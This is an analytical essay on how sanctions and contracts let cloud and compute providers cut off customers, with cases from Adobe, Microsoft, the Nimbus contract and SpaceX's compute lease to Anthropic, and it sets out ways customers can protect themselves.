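Adobe, which makes Photoshop, seems to have cut off far more customers than the sanction required. In August 2019, Trump signed Executive Order 13884, which blocked the property of the Venezuelan government. *Unique Challenges for U.S. Companies After New Designation* (Stinebower and Pendás Fernández, 2019) reports that companies struggled to work out the order's scope. In early October, Adobe told all its users in Venezuela that it would deactivate their accounts. It gave them until 28 October to download their work and said that the order forbade even refunds.

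But the order targeted the Venezuelan government. Under a later version of the Treasury's guidance (OFAC, 2023), Americans may deal with "the country or people of Venezuela" as long as no blocked person is involved. Adobe therefore seems to have planned to cut off designers and students whom the United States had never meant to punish. It may have been unable to tell which users worked for the Venezuelan state. If so, it had to check them all, get permission to serve them all, or serve none.

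Within days, Adobe promised refunds after all and decided to keep Behance, its site for displaying artwork, open in Venezuela, according to Thacker (2019), in *Adobe to refund Venezuelan users affected by US sanctions*. At the end of the month, it announced that the US government had granted it a licence. Adobe restored any lost access within a week and gave customers 90 days of free service.

Adobe talked to the American government and got its permission to serve users in Venezuela. Ordinary Venezuelans had little to do with the decision and nothing to concede, because nobody had asked them to change anything.

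### Weaponized interdependence

In 2019, the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman proposed a theory, weaponized interdependence, that explains a good deal of this. Networks that carry money, goods or information tend to grow around a few hubs, since a newcomer gains most by connecting where everyone else already is. Efficiency and profit drive this growth, but each hub ends up under some state's jurisdiction. A state with authority over a hub, and the laws and agencies to exercise it, can use the hub to watch others, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect, or shut them out, which they call the chokepoint effect.

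One of their main examples is SWIFT, the messaging system that banks use to arrange international payments. Its headquarters are in Belgium, yet it suspended some Iranian banks in November 2018 while the United States was threatening sanctions against those who dealt with Iran. Christakis notes that the EU publicly regretted the suspension. A government can evidently have authority over a hub outside its territory if the hub's owner needs access to that country's market.

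The theory explains why a decision in Brussels could disrupt an office in Mumbai and one in Washington could affect a prosecutor in The Hague. It also explains why neither government needed to send Microsoft an order. Microsoft has staff, property and customers in both jurisdictions, so a general threat of penalties was enough. Surveillance, the other half of the theory, plays no visible part in these four cases, although Europeans have long worried about American access to their data.

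The chokepoint idea fits some services better than others. Shutting someone out of a hub does lasting harm only if they have no other route. Khan soon had a Swiss email account, and Nayara found an Indian one, but ATB couldn't find another way into Europe's payment system in time. Email is a weak chokepoint for anyone who can do without their old messages, while payments are a strong one. An organisation's whole office system, such as the ICC's, falls somewhere in between.

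Farrell and Newman's theory is mainly about states, and it doesn't explain why Amazon and Microsoft treated the same bank so differently under the same sanctions. Explaining that difference requires looking at the companies.

### Are providers just instruments?

Charlie Maynard, an MP on the committee that questioned Milward, thinks Microsoft's wishes hardly matter. "The US Government have a much bigger stick on Microsoft than anybody else," he said, adding that Microsoft will comply if the government insists. The four cases support him on one important point. None of these cut-offs would have happened without a sanction, and Microsoft had no quarrel of its own with Nayara, Khan or ATB.

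Microsoft's best-known reassurance may also not apply when sanctions cause a cut-off. Fortune reported that in April 2025 the company promised to contest any government order to suspend cloud operations in Europe, in court if necessary. But a sanctions listing isn't an order to Microsoft. If the company's own lawyers conclude that it can't legally serve a customer, there may be no order to contest.

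The opposing argument is that the power is the company's, because providers make some of the decisions themselves. Nayara blamed its outage on Microsoft's "unilateral interpretation" of the sanctions and called it corporate overreach. Providers had some discretion over at least the speed of a cut-off, its scope and when to restore service. Amazon and Microsoft chose different speeds at ATB, Adobe chose to cut off a whole country, and Microsoft restored Nayara's service while the EU's sanctions were still in force.

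This discretion is real, but it isn't much like the power Amazon used against Parler. These companies read the sanctions broadly to avoid government penalties, not to pursue aims of their own, and they became more generous when a government gave permission or a court penalized refusal. The Amsterdam judge, for example, set a penalty of €10 million a day for refusal by Microsoft. A customer's best protection against an overcautious provider may therefore be a local court with authority over one of the provider's subsidiaries.

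A provider that cuts off a customer for fear of sanctions can't promise to restore service in return for better behaviour. Only the government can make that offer, by agreeing to lift the sanction. So any leverage in these cases belongs mostly to governments, although the companies' choices determine how much damage a customer suffers in the first few weeks.

Having leverage over an organisation doesn't guarantee that it will comply. Washington wanted to stop the ICC from pursuing Americans and Israelis, but in August 2026, after 18 months of sanctions, the court still said it would "continue to fully discharge its mandate". The sanctions did hurt the court. Six senior officials had left by May 2025, and an investigation in Sudan had stalled, according to a lawyer for one of the prosecutors. But much of that harm came from travel bans, frozen bank accounts and nervous partner organisations,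 so it is weak evidence of what the loss of cloud services could achieve alone.

### More than one switch

Christakis argues that several governments have a "kill switch" over digital services, though European politicians usually talk about it as Washington's. In 2024 the EU made Microsoft cut off Russian companies' business software. It later used its own kill switch against Nayara, probably without meaning to, while its politicians were warning about America's. Christakis adds Britain and India to the list of jurisdictions whose laws can interrupt digital services.

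The United States isn't the only government whose sanctions can lead a provider to cut off a customer, but its sanctions seem to have more force than the EU's. Microsoft restored Nayara's service within days, even though the EU's listing was still in place. It has announced nothing similar for Khan, and its relationship with the ICC got worse as the American sanctions grew. An American company has more to lose from a conflict with the US government than from one with the EU. Two cases are too few to be sure, especially since Nayara had a court on its side and Khan, as far as anyone has reported, never sued Microsoft.

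Christakis's remedy is a set of shared rules, which democracies would negotiate through bodies such as the G20 and the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries. The rules would do four things:

- define how sanctions apply to digital services
- let the authorities of different countries consult each other quickly when their laws conflict
- protect essential and humanitarian services from interruption
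- guarantee affected customers due process and some transparency.

His model is the OECD's existing principles on when governments may demand data from private companies. He also points to the talks between the EU and the United States on sharing electronic evidence, which began in 2019 but have stalled.

Shared definitions would probably have helped Adobe's customers. If the rules had plainly allowed ordinary users in a sanctioned country to keep their accounts, Adobe's lawyers would have had little to fear. Quick consultation might have prevented Nayara's outage, and a guaranteed winding-down period might have let ATB's trustees get their records without a lawsuit. In each case, the governments had no strong interest in the particular harm the cut-off did.

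The ICC is a harder case for the proposal. The United States wanted to deprive Khan of technological support, and has since set out to cripple the whole court, which most EU governments support. Clearer rules can prevent a cut-off that nobody intended, but they can't do much when one government wants the service to stop and another wants it to continue. Christakis himself admitted in September 2025 that the political climate was poor for an agreement, and suggested that lawyers and officials do the preparatory work until it improves.

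## Can customers protect themselves against being cut off?

Until governments agree to Christakis's rules, customers have to protect themselves. A large customer can get the provider to give up, by contract, its right to stop the service. Others can prepare to leave quickly, or run the software on machines the provider can't reach. All of these protections work better when the provider chooses to cut a customer off than when a government compels it to.

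### Israel's Nimbus contract

In 2021, Google and Amazon signed a $1.2 billion contract, known as Project Nimbus, to provide the Israeli government with cloud computing and AI services for an initial seven years. In October 2025, +972 Magazine, Local Call and the Guardian reported on leaked Israeli Finance Ministry documents, including a finalised version of the contract. According to their investigation, the companies may not restrict how Israel uses their products, even if that use breaches their terms of service or they later change their policies. If they restrict it anyway, they face a lawsuit and heavy financial penalties. Israel may "make use of any service" as long as it doesn't break Israeli law, infringe copyright or resell the technology.

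The officials who drafted the contract worried that a foreign court might order a cut-off, or that the companies might give in to their employees or shareholders. One document describes the danger that the companies would "decide that a certain customer is causing them damage" and stop selling to it. Microsoft did something similar in 2025, when it restricted Unit 8200's access to its services.

Another leaked term requires Google and Amazon to alert Israel if a foreign court makes them hand over Israeli data and forbids them to say so. The company does this by paying Israel a sum based on the dialling code of the country that issued the order. For an American order, the code is +1, so it would pay 1,000 shekels. Israel would then know that its data had been handed over, but the term does nothing to keep the service running.

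Amazon replied that it has no processes "to circumvent our confidentiality obligations" and doesn't discuss its customers. Google called the accusations false, according to Engadget's *Google and Amazon's Israeli cloud contracts reportedly require them to sidestep legal*. Google said that a request for proposals, the document a buyer uses to invite bids, "does not reflect a final contract". It mentioned the acceptable use policy that governs Nimbus but declined to say which of Israel's demands it had accepted. Israel's Finance Ministry denied making anyone break the law but confirmed that both companies have "stringent contractual obligations that safeguard Israel's vital interests".

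None of these replies clearly denies that the contract bans restricting service. The reporters say they saw the finalised contract, and Google's point about requests for proposals would matter only if they had seen just a draft. The evidence for the ban is therefore fairly strong, although the contract's full text is still secret.

### Why a provider would agree

A government has the most bargaining power before it signs, when it can still choose another bidder and has no systems to move. Once its ministries run on a provider's cloud, leaving becomes expensive and the provider gains bargaining power. Microsoft also bid for Nimbus. It lost partly because it refused some of Israel's terms, according to a Guardian report cited by Engadget. If that's right, Israel used competition among the three largest providers to get a promise that none of them offers in its standard contract.

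Suppose a bidder expects to make $100 million from such a contract. It thinks there is a 5% chance that it will one day badly want to suspend the customer. Being unable to do so would then cost it $500 million in lawsuits, boycotts and lost staff. The expected cost of giving up the right is therefore $25 million, so the bidder signs. It would refuse only if it put the chance above 20%. In 2021, 20% would have seemed high, and Israeli officials thought legal challenges abroad were unlikely.

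A small company can't bargain like this, because no provider needs its business enough to rewrite the contract. Even a government is protected only under the contracts it has negotiated. Globes reported that Israel's military intelligence and Defense Ministry had bought from Microsoft outside the Nimbus tender, under a standard commercial contract, and stored the disputed data abroad. That made it easy for Microsoft to end the service unilaterally.

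### Would the promise survive a foreign order?

No court appears to have tested the Nimbus terms. They should work well against a cut-off that the provider chooses to make, because the penalties give managers a reason to resist a campaign by their own staff.

Contractual protections are weaker against a compelled cut-off, because a contract can't release an American company from American law. Israeli officials seem to have understood this, noting that their demands about American data orders "might collide" with US law and that the companies would then have to choose between "violating the contract or violating their legal obligations". Amazon and Google would face the same choice if the US government sanctioned an Israeli ministry. They would probably break the contract, since they could otherwise be prosecuted in the country where they earn much of their money.

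The clause might still get Israel compensation for a cutoff it could not prevent. Globes says that the contract provides for arbitration. An arbitrator could perhaps award damages even if the provider had no lawful way to continue.

The location of the machines may matter more than the clause. Under Nimbus, Israel's data is on servers in Israel. A judge there could order the provider's subsidiary to keep them running, much as the Amsterdam judge ordered Microsoft to open Amsterdam Trade Bank's records. But according to Globes, most of the AI processing still took place abroad in October 2025. An Israeli court could do little about machines in another country.

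### What makes leaving slow

Customers without Israel's bargaining power can instead try to reduce the time they would need to switch providers. The main obstacle is usually software that works with only one provider. A company can copy a plain virtual machine to another cloud fairly easily. But if it has built its product around Amazon's own database, as Parler nearly did, its engineers must rewrite and retest the parts that use the database. The engineers may also know only one provider's tools, so while the service is down they would have to learn new ways to control access and spot failures.

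Many companies don't know what they would have to move. In a survey by the consulting firm Capgemini, only 14% of organisations could see all their dependencies across their wider technology systems (*Most organizations say full digital sovereignty is an unrealistic goal*, 2026). A company may find out that its payroll depends on a particular cloud only when it loses access to that cloud.

Providers have also charged customers for taking data out. At 5 cents a gigabyte, a plausible list price, moving the 8,000 terabytes that Unit 8200 reportedly stored would cost $400,000. A small film archive might not be able to pay that, though a military easily could. Google, Amazon and Microsoft said in 2024 that they would waive these fees for customers leaving altogether.

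The EU's Data Act, most of which has applied since September 2025, goes further. As adopted in 2023, it does several things for customers who want to switch:

- It limits the notice they must give to two months.
- It gives the provider 30 days after that to complete the move, or up to seven months if 30 days is technically unfeasible.
- It bans switching charges, including data transfer fees, from 12 January 2027.
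- It requires providers of raw machines and storage to help customers get comparable results at the new provider, and most other cloud services to offer open interfaces and exportable data.

These rules should make planned moves cheaper. They help much less in a sudden cut-off, because they give rights to customers who decide to leave, not to those whose provider has suspended them. Customers also still have to rewrite their software and train their staff. The rules' main value against a cut-off may be that a company that has already moved some of its systems knows how to move the rest.

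Customers can also rent from several providers at once, as some large AI developers do. According to Forrester's *Digital Sovereignty*, almost half of the people in charge of cloud services think that sovereignty rules will lead them to use more providers. But using two clouds helps a customer leave one faster only if each can do the other's work. For example, if a company keeps its website on AWS and its accounts on Azure, either provider can stop part of its business.

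### How fast could companies leave?

Several surveys from 2026 tried to measure this, and the companies behind them all had something to sell. *Nine-in-ten businesses can't ditch their cloud provider* (Woollacott, 2026) describes a survey by Leaseweb, which rents out servers in competition with the big clouds. Civo, a British provider that also competes with them, published *Two-thirds of UK businesses want to switch cloud providers* (2026). *Cloud Cutoff Would Paralyze 97% of IT Teams, Study Finds* (Blake, 2026) reports on a Futurum Research study apparently paid for by Red Hat, which sells software that runs on many clouds. TechRadar's *75% of European businesses fear a US tech kill switch* covers a survey by Proton, which sells a product for keeping a business running through an outage. Capgemini advises companies on reducing their dependence, although it has also been an AWS partner for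 more than 18 years, according to TechIntelPro.

| Behind the survey | Who answered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Leaseweb | Businesses in countries including the US, UK, Germany and the Netherlands | 11% could leave their largest provider within three weeks; 55% would need over three months or couldn't leave at present |
| Red Hat | Large companies | 2.9% could move critical systems to another provider within 30 days |
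| Capgemini | 1,300 executives, all from organisations with revenue or budgets above $1 billion | 36% would need over 12 months to leave a critical provider; one in 10 has no viable alternative |
| Civo | 1,000 British IT leaders | One in four could leave a major American provider entirely |
| Proton | 1,500 businesses in the UK, France and Germany | 54.5% would not survive more than a day without American digital services |

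The first two results are hard to reconcile. More companies should be able to leave in 30 days than in three weeks, yet Red Hat's 30-day figure is about a quarter of Leaseweb's three-week figure. The surveys had different respondents, who probably differed on which systems were critical. Capgemini's "critical provider" could also be a supplier of hardware or software. The figures support only the rough conclusion that few companies could leave within a month and many would need far longer.

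The headlines overstate the data. Lo (2026), in *Futurum Research study*, on Red Hat's own site, writes that 97% of corporate IT teams "cannot survive a cloud cutoff", but a company that needs six weeks to move hasn't necessarily failed. Proton's figure is also hard to take literally, since Nayara Energy lost its Microsoft email for at least two days and stayed in business.

All these answers are guesses by people who haven't tried to leave in an emergency. Some will be too optimistic, as Matze was when he predicted that Parler would be back in 12 hours. Others may be too pessimistic, because a company in a crisis can pay for extra help and restore only what it needs most. Having a plan helps less than one might hope. Red Hat reports that nearly 40% of organisations with an exit plan still expect moderate to significant disruption, while another 30% have no defined strategy.

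### Why so few have moved

In Civo's survey, 66% of British IT leaders said they would consider switching, but only 15% had successfully moved to a domestic provider. The share who expected to become more tied to the American clouds rose from 12% to 28% in a year. A study by the research firm SlashData found that companies withdraw from public clouds less often than the debate about digital sovereignty suggests, according to Netzwoche's *Die Public Cloud ist noch lange nicht am Ende* (2026) ("The public cloud is far from finished").

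One explanation is that companies feel trapped, as Civo's chief executive argues. But many may have decided that the protection isn't worth the price. Leaseweb's respondents said they would pay an average of about 16% more for greater control and freedom to move. For a company that spends €1 million a year on cloud services, that is €160,000 a year. If a cut-off would cost the company €7 million, preventing it is worth the extra spending only if it would otherwise have at least a 2.3% chance of happening each year, or about once every 44 years.

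A furniture shop in Lyon is unlikely to face a risk that high, but an oil refiner with a large Russian shareholder plainly does, as does a court that has issued warrants for a foreign prime minister. So it may make sense for most companies to stay with Amazon or Microsoft and for a few to spend heavily on leaving. A government, however, has to consider the combined risk to the whole country, because a single sanction or dispute could affect thousands of companies at once, and none of them has a reason to pay for the others' protection.

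### What a sovereign cloud protects

A sovereign cloud lets a customer keep much of the provider's technology while limiting the provider's control. Microsoft launched its version in June 2025. According to heise online's *Sovereign by customer request*, it includes a public cloud with extra controls, a private cloud on the customer's premises, and national clouds that Microsoft offers with local companies. *Microsoft adds EU access oversight and offline AI to its sovereign cloud* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes additions that Microsoft announced in October 2026. Some are meant to stop outsiders from reading data, and others to keep the service running.

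Singal (2026), in *Microsoft expands sovereign cloud offerings as data control concerns grow*, reports that Microsoft's cloud customers can now keep their master encryption key in hardware they own or with a trusted third party. Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. A cloud typically uses many keys for the data and one master key to unlock the others. Microsoft previously kept the master key in its own data centres, in special hardware that the customer controlled. If an American court orders Microsoft to hand over stored files, Microsoft can now supply only scrambled data unless the customer's key system unlocks it.

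Customers who hold the only encryption key can keep a cloud provider from reading their stored data, but the provider can still cut off their access to it. Encryption also protects data less while a program is running, because ordinary computers have to decrypt data in memory to work on it. Microsoft sells machines that encrypt the memory too, but it can switch off any that it hosts.

With another tool, Data Guardian, a European partner oversees remote logins by Microsoft's engineers to customers' live systems in the EU and its close trading partners. A separate tool records each access in a log that nobody can alter undetected. Together, they make it harder for an engineer in Seattle to copy a ministry's files unnoticed. But the partner would still need Microsoft's software, and probably its help, to run the cloud for long without Microsoft's engineers.

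Microsoft has also set up a board of European nationals to oversee its European data centres, and has committed in government contracts to keep services running, according to Technology Magazine (2025). Those commitments resemble a mild form of the Nimbus terms. A customer could enforce them in a European court, although Microsoft's American parent still owns the company that made them.

Amazon built a separate European cloud in Germany. Staff in the EU operate it, and TechIntelPro describes its operations as EU-only. Google works with S3NS, a French company controlled by the defence group Thales, to offer a cloud that S3NS runs on Google's technology. Google also sells a version of its cloud that needs no connection to Google's network. The S3NS arrangement probably gives the best protection against an order to switch off a hosted service, because the people who operate it work for a French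 company, but S3NS still depends on Google for new versions of the software.

### Running without a connection

The strongest protection is for customers to run everything on their own machines, disconnected from the provider. Azure Local runs Microsoft's cloud software in the customer's own data centre. Since November 2026 it has offered AI models and programming tools that work fully offline, according to Microsoft (2026). Microsoft can't turn off disconnected machines by suspending an account.

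But a customer that normally stays connected must be able to disconnect before the provider acts, or at least without the provider's help. In November, Microsoft was only previewing a way to switch a running system from connected to disconnected operation. Microsoft 365 Local, which covers email and shared documents, was also in preview, for approved customers. An organisation in the ICC's position could not have assumed it would be approved.

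A customer that runs its systems offline still depends on its supplier. Programs need updates, especially to fix security flaws, and a system that misses them becomes riskier every month. Many licences expire, and some programs stop working or lose features if they can't confirm that the customer has paid. Before buying, a customer should therefore ask how long the software will run without contacting Microsoft, and whether continued use would be legal after a cut-off.

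Customers that run their own machines can still depend on software licences, and the supplier can change how they pay without cutting them off. After Broadcom bought VMware, whose software many companies use to run virtual machines in their own data centres, it moved customers to subscriptions and changed the terms for renewal. Capgemini Research Institute's *Digital sovereignty* (2026) gives this as an example of commercial dependence.

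Customers that run their own machines still depend on hardware suppliers, though losing a supplier affects them more slowly than losing a cloud service. Microsoft is adding support for Nvidia's chips in machines from Dell, HPE and Lenovo to run large AI systems on Azure Local. Equipment that a customer has already installed keeps working under an export ban, but the customer may be unable to replace or expand it. AI models also become outdated quickly, so a ministry that can run only the model it downloaded last year may fall behind even if its systems never go down.

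Still, these problems are much better than Parler's. A company whose machines keep running for a year after its supplier leaves has a year to find another supplier. In the simple model, that removes the daily losses and leaves mainly the cost of moving. Many Russian companies used their old Western software this way. But the customer must buy enough machines for its busiest day and employ people to look after them, costs that many companies rented a cloud to avoid.

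### What governments can add

Governments can use their spending to put pressure on providers. Stan reports that British public bodies spent £17.7 billion with major technology suppliers, including £9.9 billion with the big American clouds and their resellers. That £9.9 billion averages about £9 million for each of the roughly 1,100 bodies in the data. A single council or hospital spending that much has little hope of getting terms like those in Israel's Nimbus contract. If the bodies negotiated together, they could offer a contract several times the size of Nimbus, and perhaps ask for long notice periods and guaranteed access to data after a cut-off.

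A government can also buy from another provider. The European Commission has sought support for favouring European suppliers in public purchasing, according to Clifford Chance's *Deconstructing and achieving digital sovereignty for Europe* (2026). In June 2026 the EU launched a Tech Sovereignty Package, which includes a Cloud and AI Development Act. Capgemini's September report calls the package "adopted", but in October Singal quoted an analyst who still spoke of a proposed law that would limit the use of American clouds for sensitive government data. The descriptions may differ because the Commission formally adopts its proposals before the Parliament and the member states vote on them.

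Regulators can force companies to prepare for being cut off. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act makes banks and insurers manage the risk of relying too heavily on one technology supplier, and plan how they would leave it. This partly solves the problem of companies ignoring the risk to everyone else. But it doesn't create new suppliers, and every bank's exit plan may name the same alternative.

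The most drastic threat Europe could make is to exclude American providers from its market. TechRadar describes a fear among Europeans that a trade dispute could escalate until Europe bans American technology companies. The threat gives Washington some reason for restraint, since the companies would lose a great deal of revenue. But a ban would also cut off Europe's own hospitals and businesses, so the threat isn't very believable while Europe depends so heavily on American clouds.

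A few public bodies have moved. In 2025, the German state of Schleswig-Holstein transferred more than 40,000 mailboxes from Microsoft's email software to an open-source system. It estimated that its wider switch would have a one-off cost of about €9 million in 2026 and save more than €15 million in licence fees that year. If so, the savings would cover the cost in a little over seven months. But these are the government's own estimates, and the state mostly replaced office software, so they are a poor guide to the cost of moving large databases or AI systems out of a rented cloud.

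## How much power do compute owners have over the AI companies that rent from them?

Nobody has publicly reported a compute owner cutting off a leading AI developer. A threat could have stayed secret, but millions of users would notice if OpenAI or Anthropic lost most of its machines. The evidence therefore comes mainly from contracts and from what companies tell investors. A lot of this evidence appeared in 2026 because SpaceX and Anthropic both filed to sell shares to the public, which in the United States requires companies to describe their main risks and obligations.

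Since May 2026, SpaceX has rented hundreds of thousands of chips to Anthropic, whose Claude models compete with SpaceX's own model, Grok.

### Why AI chips are harder to replace than web servers

Parler needed only some spare servers, and it eventually found enough at a small company in Los Angeles. A leading AI developer needs at least 100,000 specialised chips, with the power and cooling to run them, and no small provider has spare capacity on that scale. Colossus 1, the Memphis data centre that Anthropic first rented from SpaceX, has over 220,000 Nvidia chips and more than 300 megawatts of capacity, roughly the average power use of 250,000 American homes.

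Large providers have little to spare either. In June 2026 SpaceX told the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) that there was a "shortage of frontier AI compute capacity", according to *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026). An analyst interviewed in Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* warns that contracted capacity isn't the same as capacity that has power, permits and working machines. The wait between contract and delivery can be long. In July 2026 the data centre company TeraWulf disclosed a lease of about 401 megawatts in Kentucky, scheduled for delivery across 2027 and 2028, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*.

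A developer could build its own data centre, but probably not before a typical notice period ran out. Musk's AI company xAI, now part of SpaceX, said it built the first 100,000-chip phase of its Colossus data centre inside an existing factory in 122 days and doubled it in another 92, about seven months in total. The industry regarded that as extraordinarily fast.

AI software is also harder to move than a website, which runs on almost any provider's processors. Most developers write for Nvidia's graphics processors (GPUs), but Google rents out its own chips, called TPUs, and Amazon has one called Trainium. Each kind comes with its own programming tools, so engineers moving a model from one to another have to rewrite and tune the routines that do the heaviest calculations, then check that the model still answers as well as before.

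Anthropic runs its models on Amazon's Trainium chips, Google's TPUs, and GPUs from Nvidia and AMD. It told investors that the software dividing work among these chips took "years of significant investment to build" (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*). Because it has this software, Anthropic can look for replacement compute from more suppliers than a developer that has only used Nvidia chips.

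### Training and serving

Developers use chips for two main jobs. Training creates a model, and serving runs the finished model to answer users' requests.

An AI developer that is cut off can quickly move its most valuable property, the model, but may have no machines to run it on. A large training run usually needs many thousands of chips close together, linked by a very fast network, for weeks or months. The software regularly saves a checkpoint, a copy of the model as it stands. If the developer also keeps its checkpoints elsewhere, a cut-off destroys very little finished work. A checkpoint for a model with a trillion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) might take up 16 terabytes. A link carrying 100 gigabits a second could transfer that in about 21 minutes, whereas the 8,000 terabytes that Unit 8200 reportedly stored would take about a week.

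Suppose a training run needs 100,000 chips for 90 days, and the cloud provider takes them back on day 60. If the developer needs 45 days to find another 100,000, the model will be 45 days late. If it can get 50,000 immediately, the remaining 30 days of work will take about 60, and the model will be about 30 days late. The public may never hear about the delay, but a month matters to a company whose rivals release new models every few months.

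Losing machines that serve users does harm within minutes, but the developer can replace them bit by bit, because each request needs only a few chips and it doesn't matter much if the next one goes to a data center in another state. The developer can also ration its remaining capacity. Anthropic did this in early 2026, when demand exceeded its capacity, by imposing usage limits that annoyed customers.

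Anthropic used the SpaceX machines to raise those limits, at least at first, according to The Next Web's *Musk walks back the Anthropic Colossus deal to a six-month lease*. If SpaceX took the machines back, Anthropic would probably have to lower the limits again. It could instead move chips from training to serving, which would keep customers happy but delay its next model.

### How SpaceX became the landlord

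The companies announced the deal on 6 May 2026. Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said its revenue and usage had grown at an annual rate of 80-fold in the first quarter, when it had planned for 10-fold. SpaceX, meanwhile, had spare computing capacity. Musk's company had built Colossus 1 to train Grok, then moved the training to a newer data centre, Colossus 2. Grok had too few users to fill Colossus 1, and by one report Musk's AI business was using only 11% of its chips' potential.

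In February Musk called Anthropic "misanthropic" and "evil", but after meeting its leaders he wrote that nobody had set off his "evil detector". He also said SpaceX could take its machines back if Anthropic's AI did things that "harm humanity". Roytburg (2026), in *Elon Musk called Anthropic ‘evil’ 3 months ago*, calls this a kill-switch clause, but notes that it wasn't in the press release and may not be in the contract.

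Nobody outside the companies can easily check what the agreements say. When the SEC's staff asked SpaceX whether it had considered filing them, SpaceX replied that it didn't have to because they were ordinary business contracts. The terms that both companies have described to investors let either side leave on 90 days' notice after an initial period, and don't mention harm to humanity.

A special clause might not add much. After the initial period, SpaceX can end the lease on 90 days' notice for any reason, including a dislike of what Claude says. The clause would matter if it let SpaceX act during the initial period or without that notice. Standard cloud contracts often include a similar power already. AWS, for example, can suspend a customer immediately for several kinds of misuse.

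Musk's condition is also a poor way to influence Anthropic, because Anthropic can't comply with a rule if it doesn't know what the rule forbids. "Harm humanity" could mean helping someone build a biological weapon or giving answers that Musk finds too left-wing. Later in May, Musk gave another reason he might take the machines back, which Anthropic's behaviour wouldn't affect: SpaceX might need them itself "if compute gets super tight".

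### Is it a 180-day lease or a three-year one?

In May, SpaceX told investors that Anthropic would pay $1.25 billion a month until May 2029. News reports, such as Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026), valued the deal at nearly $45 billion. About a week later, Musk described it on X as a 180-day lease with 90 days' notice on either side. He added, "The short term was our request, not Anthropic's."

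| Date in 2026 | Who described the lease | Monthly price at full capacity | Latest end | When either side could leave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 May | SpaceX, first public filing | $1.25 billion | May 2029 | On 90 days' notice |
| Late May | Musk, on X | Not given | Not given | 180-day lease, 90 days' notice |
| 12 June | SpaceX, final prospectus | $1.25 billion | May 2029 | On 90 days' notice, after the first three months |
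| 26 October | Anthropic, first public filing | About $3.1 billion | During 2029 | On 90 days' notice, after January 2027 for one agreement and March 2027 for another |

Three months plus 90 days' notice is about 180 days, so Musk seems to have given the shortest time the lease could last, while the first headlines gave the longest. The Next Web read his post as 180 days followed by a right to give 90 days' notice, but the June prospectus fits three months plus notice. At $1.25 billion a month, a six-month lease is worth at most $7.5 billion, a sixth of the sum in the headlines.

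The June terms would have let either company leave by early November. Instead they expanded the deal. In its registration statement of 26 October, which Cape Fear Advisors quotes at length, Anthropic said it had agreed to spend up to $120.5 billion with SpaceX, up from $84.5 billion in a confidential draft that Reuters saw in September. It expected to receive the full capacity, and to pay about $3.1 billion a month, from December. Anthropic repeated the October ceiling and monthly price in an amendment of 10 November, according to a Chinese report, 凤凰网's *马斯克回应Anthropic或不续租SpaceX算力* (2026) ("Musk responds to report that Anthropic may not renew SpaceX compute").

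As of early December, neither company can give notice yet. If either gives notice as soon as it can, the first agreement will end by early April 2027 and the second by the end of May. Anthropic would then have paid less than $19 billion at the full rate, far below $120.5 billion.

Reflection AI, a much smaller developer than Anthropic, also has a SpaceX lease that either company can end on 90 days' notice after the first three months, according to Axios' *Open-source AI gets more compute from SpaceX* (2026). These terms appear to be SpaceX's policy, so the short notice period probably doesn't reflect any particular distrust of Anthropic.

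### What Anthropic would lose

SpaceX supplies a large part of Anthropic's compute. According to *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), Anthropic spent $9.9 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, including $5.0 billion on short-term compute. The supplier isn't named, but SpaceX reported receiving almost exactly the same amount that quarter from an unnamed "Customer B", which Bloomberg identified as Anthropic. So about half of Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure probably went to SpaceX. SpaceX's share of the actual computing would have been smaller, because Anthropic said short-term compute cost "significantly more" than comparable long-term capacity.

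At the full rate, Anthropic's lease with SpaceX will cost about $37 billion a year. Anthropic expected to pay its longer-term suppliers a total of about $46 billion in the 12 months to September 2027, so small increases in capacity from them could hardly replace SpaceX.

Replacing lost capacity in time could also be hard. Anthropic's commitments include $213.8 billion for capacity that depends on conditions, such as the supplier finding finance or a building, or that one side can terminate. It expects to pay only about $4.3 billion of this by the end of September 2027. If SpaceX gave notice in January, some of its machines would be gone in April, and much of the capacity that might replace them wouldn't be ready for at least another six months. Ninety days is far more notice than Amazon gave Parler, but a developer needs more notice than the time it takes to get new chips.

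SpaceX competes with the AI company that rents its compute, and Musk controls SpaceX. The company's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) states that he would be able to decide anything that needed shareholders' approval. Microsoft took seven weeks to restrict Unit 8200, in a process that involved a law firm and much internal argument. Musk might be able to restrict a customer much faster. The investor Gene Munster told Roytburg there was an 80% chance the deal would still exist in two years, and attributed the other 20% to Musk's habit of changing his mind.

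### What SpaceX would lose

*Anthropic is SpaceX's biggest customer, bringing in a third of revenue* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic supplied 34.5% of SpaceX's revenue in the third quarter, more than the US government did. That share should grow. If Anthropic pays $3.1 billion a month, Google (which also rents from SpaceX) pays its agreed $920 million a month, and SpaceX's other revenue stays the same, Anthropic will supply about 43% of the total, and the two tenants together will supply about 56%.

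No provider in the earlier cases depended this much on a customer. Amazon could lose Parler with no noticeable effect on its revenue, and even Unit 8200 accounted for less than 0.1% of Microsoft's.

In the third quarter, Anthropic earned about $1.72 for every dollar it spent on compute. If it earns at that rate on the machines it rents from SpaceX, losing them would reduce its sales by roughly $5.3 billion a month but save it $3.1 billion in rent, for a net loss of about $2.2 billion. SpaceX would lose the $3.1 billion in monthly rent, minus what it saved on electricity, until it found another use for the chips. The estimate of Anthropic's loss is probably too high, because these chips cost more than its others. SpaceX could therefore easily lose more than Anthropic in the first month.

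After that, the balance of power depends on who finds a replacement first, and the shortage of chips helps SpaceX. SpaceX told the SEC that it could "easily" move the capacity to other customers. It had a legal reason to say so, because a company generally has to file any contract on which its business substantially depends. But there is other evidence for the claim. Musk said in late November that Google wanted more of SpaceX's compute (Kowalski, 2026, *Musk Says Google Wants More SpaceX Compute*). Musk has an interest in reporting strong demand for his own product, and to fill the gap, a new tenant would have to pay more than three times what Google pays now. Still, SpaceX could divide the capacity among several customers and use some of it for Grok.

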